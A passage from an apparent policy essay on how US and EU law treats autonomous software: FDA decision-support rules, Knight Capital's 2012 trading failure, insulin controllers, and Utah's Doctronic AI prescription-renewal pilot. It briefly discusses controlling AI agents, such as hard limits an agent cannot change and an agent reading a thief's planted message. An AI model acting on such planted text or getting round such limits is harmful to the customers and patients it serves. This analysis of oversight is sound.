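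Marty Makary, who announced the guidance as FDA commissioner, said it was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lawyers disagree about how far it does so. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes "more than minor" and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment. Katten calls the enforcement discretion material. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no "fundamental deregulatory shift", because many existing policies remain, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

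Many AI tools give one answer, and for the companies that make them, the change can determine whether they have to deal with the FDA at all, so "incremental" understates it. But the FDA did not extend this leniency to software that takes action itself. In the examples where the FDA is lenient, a clinician considers the output, and in several the clinician should have "reviewed, revised, and finalized" it.

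### Case B in four versions

Suppose the software's output in case B is that the patient should have another 90 days of the same blood-pressure tablet. The FDA gives no example of a prescription renewal, but its reasoning can be applied to four ways of using that output.

In the most cautious version, the software drafts the order, shows the patient's latest blood pressure and kidney results, cites the guideline and waits for a physician to sign. A draft order is a single recommendation, and the FDA would not enforce the device rules if renewal at the same dose is the only clinically appropriate choice. Software that listed renewal, a change of dose and an office visit as options could be exempt from those rules.

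A version that accepts the recommendation by default is harder to classify. If the "renew" box is already ticked but the physician still has to sign, the legal status is probably the same, although the designer has made agreeing easier than disagreeing. If the order instead goes to the pharmacy after 24 hours unless the physician objects, the software is probably a device, because the order can take effect without any clinician looking at it or finalizing it. The FDA also considers the level of automation when it decides whether a clinician can review advice independently. The maker could argue that the physician is still able to review the recommendation, and that Congress required nothing more.

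If the software places the order itself, it is no longer advising a clinician. It fails the recommendation criterion because it replaces the physician's judgement, and the review criterion because no clinician reviews the order. Since it fails these criteria and its purpose is to treat high blood pressure, it is a device. Being a device does not bar it from acting alone, and the FDA has already authorised insulin systems that adjust doses automatically. Whether software may exercise a prescriber's authority is a separate question.

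In the last version, the software tells the patient, "Your readings are fine, so keep taking the tablets." This is advice in the ordinary sense, because the patient decides whether to take the tablet. The software is still a device, because the FDA applies the exemption only to advice for health care professionals. If the same message were shown to a physician instead, the software might need no FDA involvement. The agency does not pursue every health app, and its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) identifies the software it intends to oversee. Software that only asks the patient about side effects and passes the answers to a clinician has a stronger case for exemption.

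### Scheduling, billing and notes

Most of the agents that hospitals are now rolling out do administrative work, which Congress addressed in a separate exclusion from the device definition. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online guide for developers, explains that section 520(o)(1)(A) excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The statute's examples include billing, appointment schedules, admissions and determining eligibility for health benefits. Another exclusion covers electronic records that serve the same purpose as a paper chart, provided the software does not interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) covers both exclusions.

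The administrative exclusion has no equivalent of the review criterion, so a scheduling agent can book, move and cancel appointments without anyone's approval and still fall outside device law. Congress presumably saw little danger to patients in scheduling software.

Administrative errors can harm patients. A scheduling agent that books a biopsy months too late may delay a cancer diagnosis. A billing agent may leave a wrong diagnosis code in a record that clinicians later read. A note-taking agent may miss a patient's remark about a penicillin allergy, so the hospital's allergy alert does not appear when a physician later prescribes penicillin. The alert is exempt decision support, and the physician can review its basis as the law requires, but the record it relies on does not include the allergy.

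The exclusion covers administrative functions, whatever the product is called. A "scheduling" agent that asks callers about chest pain and decides who needs to be seen today is assessing symptoms, and that function is probably a device. A note-taking tool that adds a diagnosis the physician never mentioned raises a similar problem. When a product combines exempt and device functions, the FDA assesses the device function under a separate policy.

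### What developers of certified records must disclose

A second set of federal rules requires some developers to explain their predictive tools, but these rules are about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing records. When ONC adopted the disclosure rules in December 2023, HHS (2023) called them the first of their kind and said that certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals.

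Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 "source attributes", together known as a model card, for each predictive tool, such as one that scores a patient's risk of returning to hospital. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applies to tools supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a separate product therefore could not count on getting a model card.

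ONC published a rule on 28 October 2026 that removes both the model cards and the risk-management duty, which remain in force until 28 December. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC scaled back its original plan considerably. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria but removed 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It kept its proposal to remove the model cards.

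According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This answers ONC's first reason well, because a purchasing committee can use the cards even if physicians don't.

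Leaving safety to the FDA works poorly for decision support, because the tools that the Cures Act exempts from FDA oversight are the ones that most need scrutiny from elsewhere. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the discrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for many of them. This goes slightly too far, since a tool should fail the review criterion, and so count as a device, if its developer explains nothing about its data and testing. But the FDA's recommendations under that criterion do not cover who paid for the tool or how the developer will monitor it after sale. Developers can also treat their own software as exempt without first getting the FDA's agreement.

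Hospitals can still demand the same information in their purchase contracts and again with each update, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large health system has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a two-physician practice probably doesn't.

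## Machines already permitted to act: trading algorithms and closed-loop medical devices

The bank guidance on models and the exemption for decision support both rely on someone considering the software's output before anything happens. But financial and medical regulators also have rules for software that is expected to act without anyone approving each action first. Stock exchanges have taken orders from computer programs for decades, and some insulin pumps adjust a patient's dose every few minutes while the patient sleeps.

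### Checks before every order

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to every order, whether a person or a program produced it, and does not mention algorithms.

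Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's controls must reject it if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. For example, if a customer has used $4.9 million of a $5 million limit, the controls will reject a further order for $200,000, regardless of why the program placed it. The controls must also reject orders with an implausible price or size and orders that look like duplicates.

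These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker's connection cannot loosen them. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In June 2026, the SEC proposed conforming amendments to the rule because it wants to repeal another rule that this one refers to, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

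### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's software ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares and had been subject to the Market Access Rule for just over a year. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

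The fault was in Knight's order router, which split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg needed a counter to detect when a parent order was complete so that it could stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

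In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

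Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool, but the tool did not display the limits, raise alerts or block orders, and it lagged when volume was high. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. These positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the router almost at once.

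Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the flag to start Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The people watching the system had authority over it, but they lacked the practical ability to intervene that a human on the loop needs.

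The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left for the market, such as a comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders. In its reviews, Knight had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. It made only narrow repairs even after losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly generated quotes from test data. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 was also defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

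The rule already required the control that would have contained the failure, but Knight had not built it, and a year of reviews and a signed certificate had not revealed that it was missing. Annual certification makes a senior person answerable, but it is weak evidence that a control works. Knight bore most of the loss, so it had a strong reason to prevent the failure. Other traders were also affected, getting better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

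### The European rules

EU law has specific rules for trading algorithms. *Commission Delegated Regulation* 2017/589 (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise each algorithm that leads to order execution before the firm deploys it. The firm must test the algorithm away from the live market and set limits on its orders and positions. Once the algorithm is live, every order must pass checks on price, value and volume.

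Several other requirements address what went wrong at Knight. A throttle must disable the system after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which is called *kill functionality*, and must know which algorithm or trader sent each order. A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have held the positions from trades its router had already made.

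Each year the firm's risk managers must write a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. If it buys its software from someone else, it remains "fully responsible" for meeting the rules.

In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, added non-binding advice in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, to catch loops like the one at Knight. It distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed, from hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override on their own. The advice followed a review prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA found that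 most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices often diverged and were "not always robust".

According to ESMA, an algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the EU's algorithmic trading rules, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. But if an algorithm sets the price, quantity or timing of an order, the firm is engaged in algorithmic trading even when a trader must authorise the order. A firm therefore has no regulatory reason to add a person who merely clicks "approve". Under US device law, by contrast, software can fall outside regulation altogether because a clinician is able to review its recommendations.

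### Insulin without a prescriber at each dose

An automated insulin system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and software, called the controller, that calculates doses. It forms a *closed loop* because the sensor measures the effect of each dose and the controller uses that measurement to set the next one, typically every five minutes. The FDA approved the first such system for sale in the US, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. It was a hybrid, meaning it adjusted background insulin by itself but still needed the patient to enter meals.

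In December 2019 the FDA authorised Control-IQ, an insulin controller from Tandem Diabetes Care, and created a category for controllers that can work with other companies' sensors and pumps. Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, giving more insulin if the level is heading too high and reducing or stopping it if the level is heading too low. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes (Brown et al., 2019), users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day, while the comparison group stayed at 59%.

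The FDA regulates insulin controllers through *special controls*, which are requirements for one type of moderate-risk device that apply on top of the general rules for all devices. The maker of an insulin controller must provide clinical data from the kind of patients who will use it and show that these patients can operate it safely. The controller must keep a log, communicate securely with the sensor and pump, and maintain safe treatment when a connection fails. The maker also needs a plan that states which of the companies whose devices are connected will handle complaints and investigate injuries.

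The connection requirement is hard to meet because these systems can safely stop delivering insulin only for a short time. Too much insulin can kill within hours, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none will also become dangerously ill. When sensor readings stop, the systems generally return to a background rate that the patient's clinician has chosen.

### A diagnosis without a clinician

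Diabetic retinopathy can damage the retina without early symptoms, and many patients with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision for this disease without a clinician interpreting the images. A clinic employee photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis.

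Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind the authorisation in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where existing staff with no experience in eye imaging took the photographs after brief training. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. The researchers had set the targets beforehand. The software had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those without it (specificity).

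The analysis covered 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The published figures are 87.2% and 90.7% because the researchers corrected for recruiting extra high-risk patients. The software missed 25 people who needed a specialist, about 4% of those it cleared. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the alternative, which for many of these patients was no eye examination.

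The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, chose to accept liability for the device's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance to cover them. It does not accept liability when a clinic ignores a referral. Abràmoff, its founder, has argued that every maker of autonomous diagnostic AI should accept liability, since a family doctor who cannot read retinal images should not be liable for the errors of a machine that does. The FDA has no part in such promises and states in its standard clearance letters that it does not evaluate liability warranties.

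### UpDoc: a language model around a fixed protocol

Unlike Control-IQ and IDx-DR, UpDoc's diabetes app converses with patients. In June 2026 the company announced that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA granted the clearance, K253281, on 23 December 2025. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin by voice or text, and the app tells them what dose to take next. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that the language model handles only the conversation, while a locked algorithm determines the dose.

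The FDA's file confirms the second half of that description. UpDoc states in its summary, attached to the clearance letter (FDA (2025)), that dosing instructions depend "solely" on a protocol defined by the prescribing clinician, who chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the method of adjustment. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* adds that the company may make certain later changes without a new application, but only if they "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs must always produce the same dose.

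Neither document mentions a language model. They describe a "Conversation Service" separate from the "Clinical Service" and refer to voice and chat as ways to enter data. The claim to be first with a language model is therefore the company's own. UpDoc did no clinical testing. The FDA relied on software, cybersecurity and usability tests to clear the app as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator into which patients type their readings.

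A fixed protocol can still set the wrong dose if the app records a glucose reading incorrectly. If a patient reports 115 and the app records 150, the protocol may raise a dose that should have stayed the same. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, so 20 units could rise only to 24, but the clinician can set a different limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a review by the clinician.

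UpDoc is less autonomous than an insulin pump because the patient still injects the dose. But clinicians do not approve each instruction, and few patients could check the calculation. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device applications, describes the design as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol.

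### Would the same arrangements work for agents?

Regulators have repeatedly permitted machines to act autonomously in finance and medicine, so the rules in these fields do not in general assume that a machine only advises a person. But regulators have attached conditions that general-purpose agents only partly meet. The retinopathy test fits this pattern less well than the other systems because it can only decide whether to refer a patient.

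| Condition | Trading algorithm | Insulin controller | Payments agent (case A) | Renewal system (case B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Orders for listed securities | Doses of one drug | Two actions, open-ended evidence | Yes, if limited to listed drugs at the same dose |
| Measurable variable | Price, order size, position | Glucose | Amount, but often not fraud | Blood pressure, but not every side effect |
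| Hard limits outside the model | The broker's order checks | The pump's maximum dose | Possible | Possible |
| Known safe state | Stop and cancel open orders | Return to the set background rate | None that suits every customer | A clinician, if one answers in time |
| Named responsible firm | The broker | The manufacturers | The bank, towards its supervisors | Depends on who runs the service |

Hard limits are the easiest of these to copy. In case A, the payment system could refuse any release above $10,000 and suspend the agent after 50 freezes in an hour. As long as the agent has no tool for changing those limits, it cannot reason its way past them, and they would contain a runaway like Knight's. They would not stop a single $9,000 transfer to a thief. Order checks work well in trading because the worst errors there are unusually large or fast, and a broker can absorb many small bad trades,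 whereas a customer may not be able to absorb one bad transfer.

Limits can do more in case B because they can check each individual request. The ordering system can block a renewal if the drug is not on an approved list, the dose has changed, or the last kidney test is more than a year old. These checks cannot detect a side effect that the patient did not mention.

Measuring outcomes is a bigger obstacle. An insulin controller gets feedback within an hour or so on whether its last dose was too small. If the payments agent releases a fraudulent transfer, the error may not come to light until the customer complains, perhaps weeks later. If it blocks a transfer and the customer gives up, the bank may never find out whether the transfer was legitimate. In case B, the patient may not have another blood test until long after the 90 days are over. Without prompt feedback, neither system can correct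 itself as a closed loop does, so the institution has to look for errors by other means.

Case A also lacks a safe state for when the agent fails. Holding every payment would protect customers from thieves but leave the building firm's workers unpaid, and releasing every payment would do the reverse. A bank could briefly hold doubtful payments and pass them to staff, but only if enough staff are on duty to clear the queue. The renewal system has a better fallback because it can send the request to a clinician, and a patient who asks two weeks before the tablets run out can usually wait a few days.

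Both trading regimes make one firm responsible for the controls, regardless of who wrote the software, and ESMA expects that firm to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. A bank could demand the same power over its agent, but the agent would still depend on a language model that the supplier can change. In trading, ESMA says firms should consider testing an algorithm again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component.

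The hardest condition to deal with is the breadth of what an agent may consider. The agent in case A is limited to two actions, but it may read anything in the customer's file, including a message written by the thief. Even in trading, where order checks already exist, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has suggested extra controls for agents. Mayer Brown's *FINRA 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists limits on what agents may do, monitoring of the systems they can access, logs of their actions and procedures for keeping a human in the loop.

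A bank could instead copy UpDoc's design, with a language model interviewing the customer and a fixed rule deciding whether to release the payment. The bank could then test the rule thoroughly and explain each outcome. But it would give up much of what it wanted from an agent, the ability to weigh evidence that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

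## Whether software may hold a prescriber's authority

An insulin controller sets each dose by itself, but a licensed clinician prescribes the system and chooses its settings. The renewal system in case B would take over the prescriber's decision. Its maker therefore has to satisfy the FDA, which decides whether the product may be sold, and the state, which decides who may prescribe.

### What a licence does

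US states let only licensed professionals prescribe, and this rule covers renewals but not refills, which the original prescription already allows. A renewal generally needs a licensed prescriber's authorisation, which pharmacists typically can't give (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

To get a licence, a physician must earn a medical degree, pass national examinations and train under supervision. The state medical board then has power over that physician for as long as they practise. If a patient complains that a physician kept renewing a blood thinner without asking about bleeding, the board can examine the records, question the physician, impose a fine, and suspend or revoke the licence. A federal database records such actions, which makes it hard for the physician to start again in another state.

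A licence establishes in advance who may authorise treatment and lets the board stop someone who does it badly. It also gives physicians a personal reason to take care, because they can lose the right to practise as well as their job.

FDA clearance allows a product to be sold, but it does not license anyone to practise medicine. For example, clearing a surgical robot does not entitle the technician who maintains it to operate on patients. A surgeon's licence also does not make it lawful to sell a robot that the FDA has not authorised.

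### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. On 6 January 2026 Utah announced that the company's AI would renew prescriptions for residents with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the country's first state-approved programme of its kind.

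Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to waive rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. Doctronic signed its contract with that office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing in October 2025. The public version, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has all three signatures despite its title.

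Under the agreement, Doctronic's software may authorise renewals to Utah pharmacists. The Division will not penalise the company under the law against unlicensed practice for these renewals, but Utah has not licensed the software. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the difference between this arrangement and a licence is mostly one of wording. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes him as saying that the state was "giving something that is not human a medical license".

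The waiver also covers the licensed provider at Doctronic whom the agreement expects to be the named prescriber on renewals. The Division will not discipline that provider for relying on the software, as long as they only lend their name and have no direct contact with the patient. A physician who reviews requests presumably does more than that and can still be disciplined. But if the system begins to act alone, each order could carry a licensed person's name without putting that person's licence at risk.

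Patients keep their right to sue, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Doctronic also remains subject to federal law, which a state cannot waive.

### From request to pharmacy

A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy an order for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply, marked as coming from an AI system.

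Requests that fall outside the guidelines or contain conflicting information go to a Doctronic physician. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The software may renew about 190 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan, or renew controlled substances or injectable drugs such as insulin.

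The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the order reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the order has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

In phase two, a physician may discover a mistake only after the patient has started taking the tablets. In phase three, no physician will see most renewals. Press accounts sometimes describe phase two as a 10% sample, which does not match the signed agreement. Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two can begin, and reaching 250 patients is not enough by itself, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

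The pilot was still in phase one on 4 November 2026, Tanner reported. Its original twelve months had ended in late October, so it presumably continues under the single extension the agreement allows. Utah has waived the law for autonomous use, but a physician still approves every order, and the system remains advisory.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first or a second reviewer agreed with 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. News reports give one figure or the other as the rate of physician agreement.

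At these percentages, the system would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests and escalate the other 280. The first reviewer would approve 655 of the renewals and want more information, such as a laboratory result, on the other 65. A second reviewer would approve 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither physician approved. Reviewers would consider 87 of the 280 escalations overly cautious.

But Utah did not report 1,000 requests. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Even 250 patients would be too few to reveal rare harms. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

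The 97% figure favours the system because second reviewers apparently saw only the cases that the first reviewer had questioned. They could change a disagreement with the AI to an agreement, but could not object to a renewal that the first reviewer had approved. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, states that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Showing that would require second reviewers to examine a sample of the approved cases too.

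A more basic limit is that reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI's questions didn't cover black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, a reviewer reading its notes might have no reason to suspect a problem.

The escalations look more reassuring, since a system that hands over too many cases inconveniences patients but rarely endangers them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and says of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Once Doctronic tunes the system, the figures from the first five months will no longer describe it.

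About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had not been told of any serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor-to-moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to abuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic's case for the pilot rests largely on an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, but there is not yet evidence that the pilot improves adherence.

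### The medical board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the Division on licensing physicians, and its members learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal needs a new clinical assessment, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

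The state refused the next day. Its AI office and licensing division replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals, and the state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

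The reply deals well with the risk in phase one. The board's clinical objection matters more for the later phases, when a patient could receive tablets before any physician has looked at the request. Oddly, Utah gave the board that helps discipline physicians for careless renewals no say over software that would do the same work. Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm, expects similar tension in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have their own programmes for waiving rules.

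Two outside groups supported the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, endorsed the suspension in May. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety, though it did not ask for a suspension. It argued that agreement between software and reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe across real patients and prescribing situations, and it warned of automation bias, the tendency to defer to software. If reviewers defer in this way, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the software is right.

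### Should the software see the medical record?

Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not the patient's kidney results, recent blood pressure or new diagnoses. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's electronic health record. It compared three options:

- Require the record, or a free video visit with a Doctronic provider, before the AI renews anything.
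- Recommend the record or a visit, let patients decline both, and record their reasons.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

The office chose the second option. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude some of the people the pilot might help most. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office also pointed out that ordinary practice often falls short of the standard critics wanted. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

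The office conceded that these comparisons are imperfect. A pharmacist can talk to the patient and may know them, and an emergency physician can examine them. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the example of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. A pharmacist can measure that patient's blood pressure, but Doctronic's system cannot. The office also acknowledged that a patient's history is most informative in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

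The office accepted this gap mainly because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included certain blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure. In the same memorandum, the office proposed requiring current laboratory results before renewals of those blood thinners and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone. Its reason for accepting the gap therefore did not fully hold, at least until Doctronic adopted the new checks.

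The office also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, taken off the list, and told Doctronic to delete a disclaimer of malpractice liability from its terms of service. The state later told the board it had removed one drug and tightened the requirements on records. These changes suggest that the board's complaints had some effect, even though the state rejected its main demand.

### The FDA stays out

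Under the reasoning in the FDA's guidance, a system that places prescription orders itself is a medical device, and Public Citizen cites legal scholars who reach the same conclusion. But Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A spokesperson told Perrone in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. The statement about chatbots fits the file on UpDoc's insulin app, which contains no mention of a language model. The FDA may have little reason to act while physicians approve every order, since the system is still close to decision support. Its position would be much harder to defend in phase two, and a later administration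 could abandon it anyway.

### The case for licensing AI

Bressman and three co-authors proposed in November 2025 that regulators license clinical AI roughly as they license clinicians. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarizes their argument.

It starts from the claim that device regulation suits a product with one maker and one narrow task. A generative system can do many tasks and may combine one company's foundation model with another's training and a third's add-ons, so it is unclear which company should answer to a regulator. This argument is persuasive for a system that diagnoses and treats any complaint a patient has, but weaker for Doctronic's pilot, which performs one task with a fixed list of drugs. The FDA has already found a way to assess UpDoc's similarly narrow app.

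Bressman and his co-authors compare AI today with medicine in the late nineteenth century, when patients faced quack remedies and physicians of very uneven training, and licensing brought common standards. Today's worries are that AI invents facts and that its performance drifts over time. The comparison supports a common standard for AI but does not show that it should be a licence, since device approval can also set one.

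Last, they match each part of a licence with an equivalent for software. An AI system would pass tests of defined competences and then complete a supervised "residency" in accredited health systems. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and how independently. The system would take updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, order repairs, or suspend or revoke its licence.

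The tests are harder to apply to software than they look, because an examination can ask only a small sample of questions. Examiners can generalize from a physician's answers, since a person who can manage complicated kidney disease will rarely fail to notice that a patient is pregnant. They cannot assume the same of software, whose strengths and weaknesses may follow a different pattern. The residency would help if it covered enough unusual patients.

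Discipline also works differently. Software has no livelihood to lose, so a penalty can deter only the company behind it, for which a fine may be a minor expense. Correction can work better than retraining a physician, because a successful repair improves every copy of the software. Suspension becomes harder as a system grows. If 100,000 patients rely on it for renewals, a board may hesitate to suspend it because all of them would need another prescriber.

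A board must also find out what happened before it can discipline anyone. It can question a physician, but it needs records to review what software did. Public Citizen wants boards to require a record of what information the AI relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. Utah's agreement provides for a log of every decision point, but it exempts Doctronic's AI from the telehealth rule on keeping medical records and making them available to patients.

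Software updates raise a problem that human licensing never had to solve. A board can treat physicians as the same people even as they learn and change, but an update can change how software behaves in cases its developers never considered. Requiring a new licence for every update would delay repairs until the regulator approved them, while requiring none would soon leave the licence covering a system that nobody had examined. Annual tests would leave up to a year between an update and the next examination.

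Michelle Mello of Stanford, writing about Utah, warned that vendors may make significant changes to a system after it has won acceptance, with less scrutiny than it first received. A licence could require new tests only when a change affects clinical decisions, much as the FDA lets UpDoc make certain changes as long as its dosing logic stays deterministic. This is practical when decisions follow a fixed protocol, but much harder when a language model makes them, because almost any change to the model could alter them.

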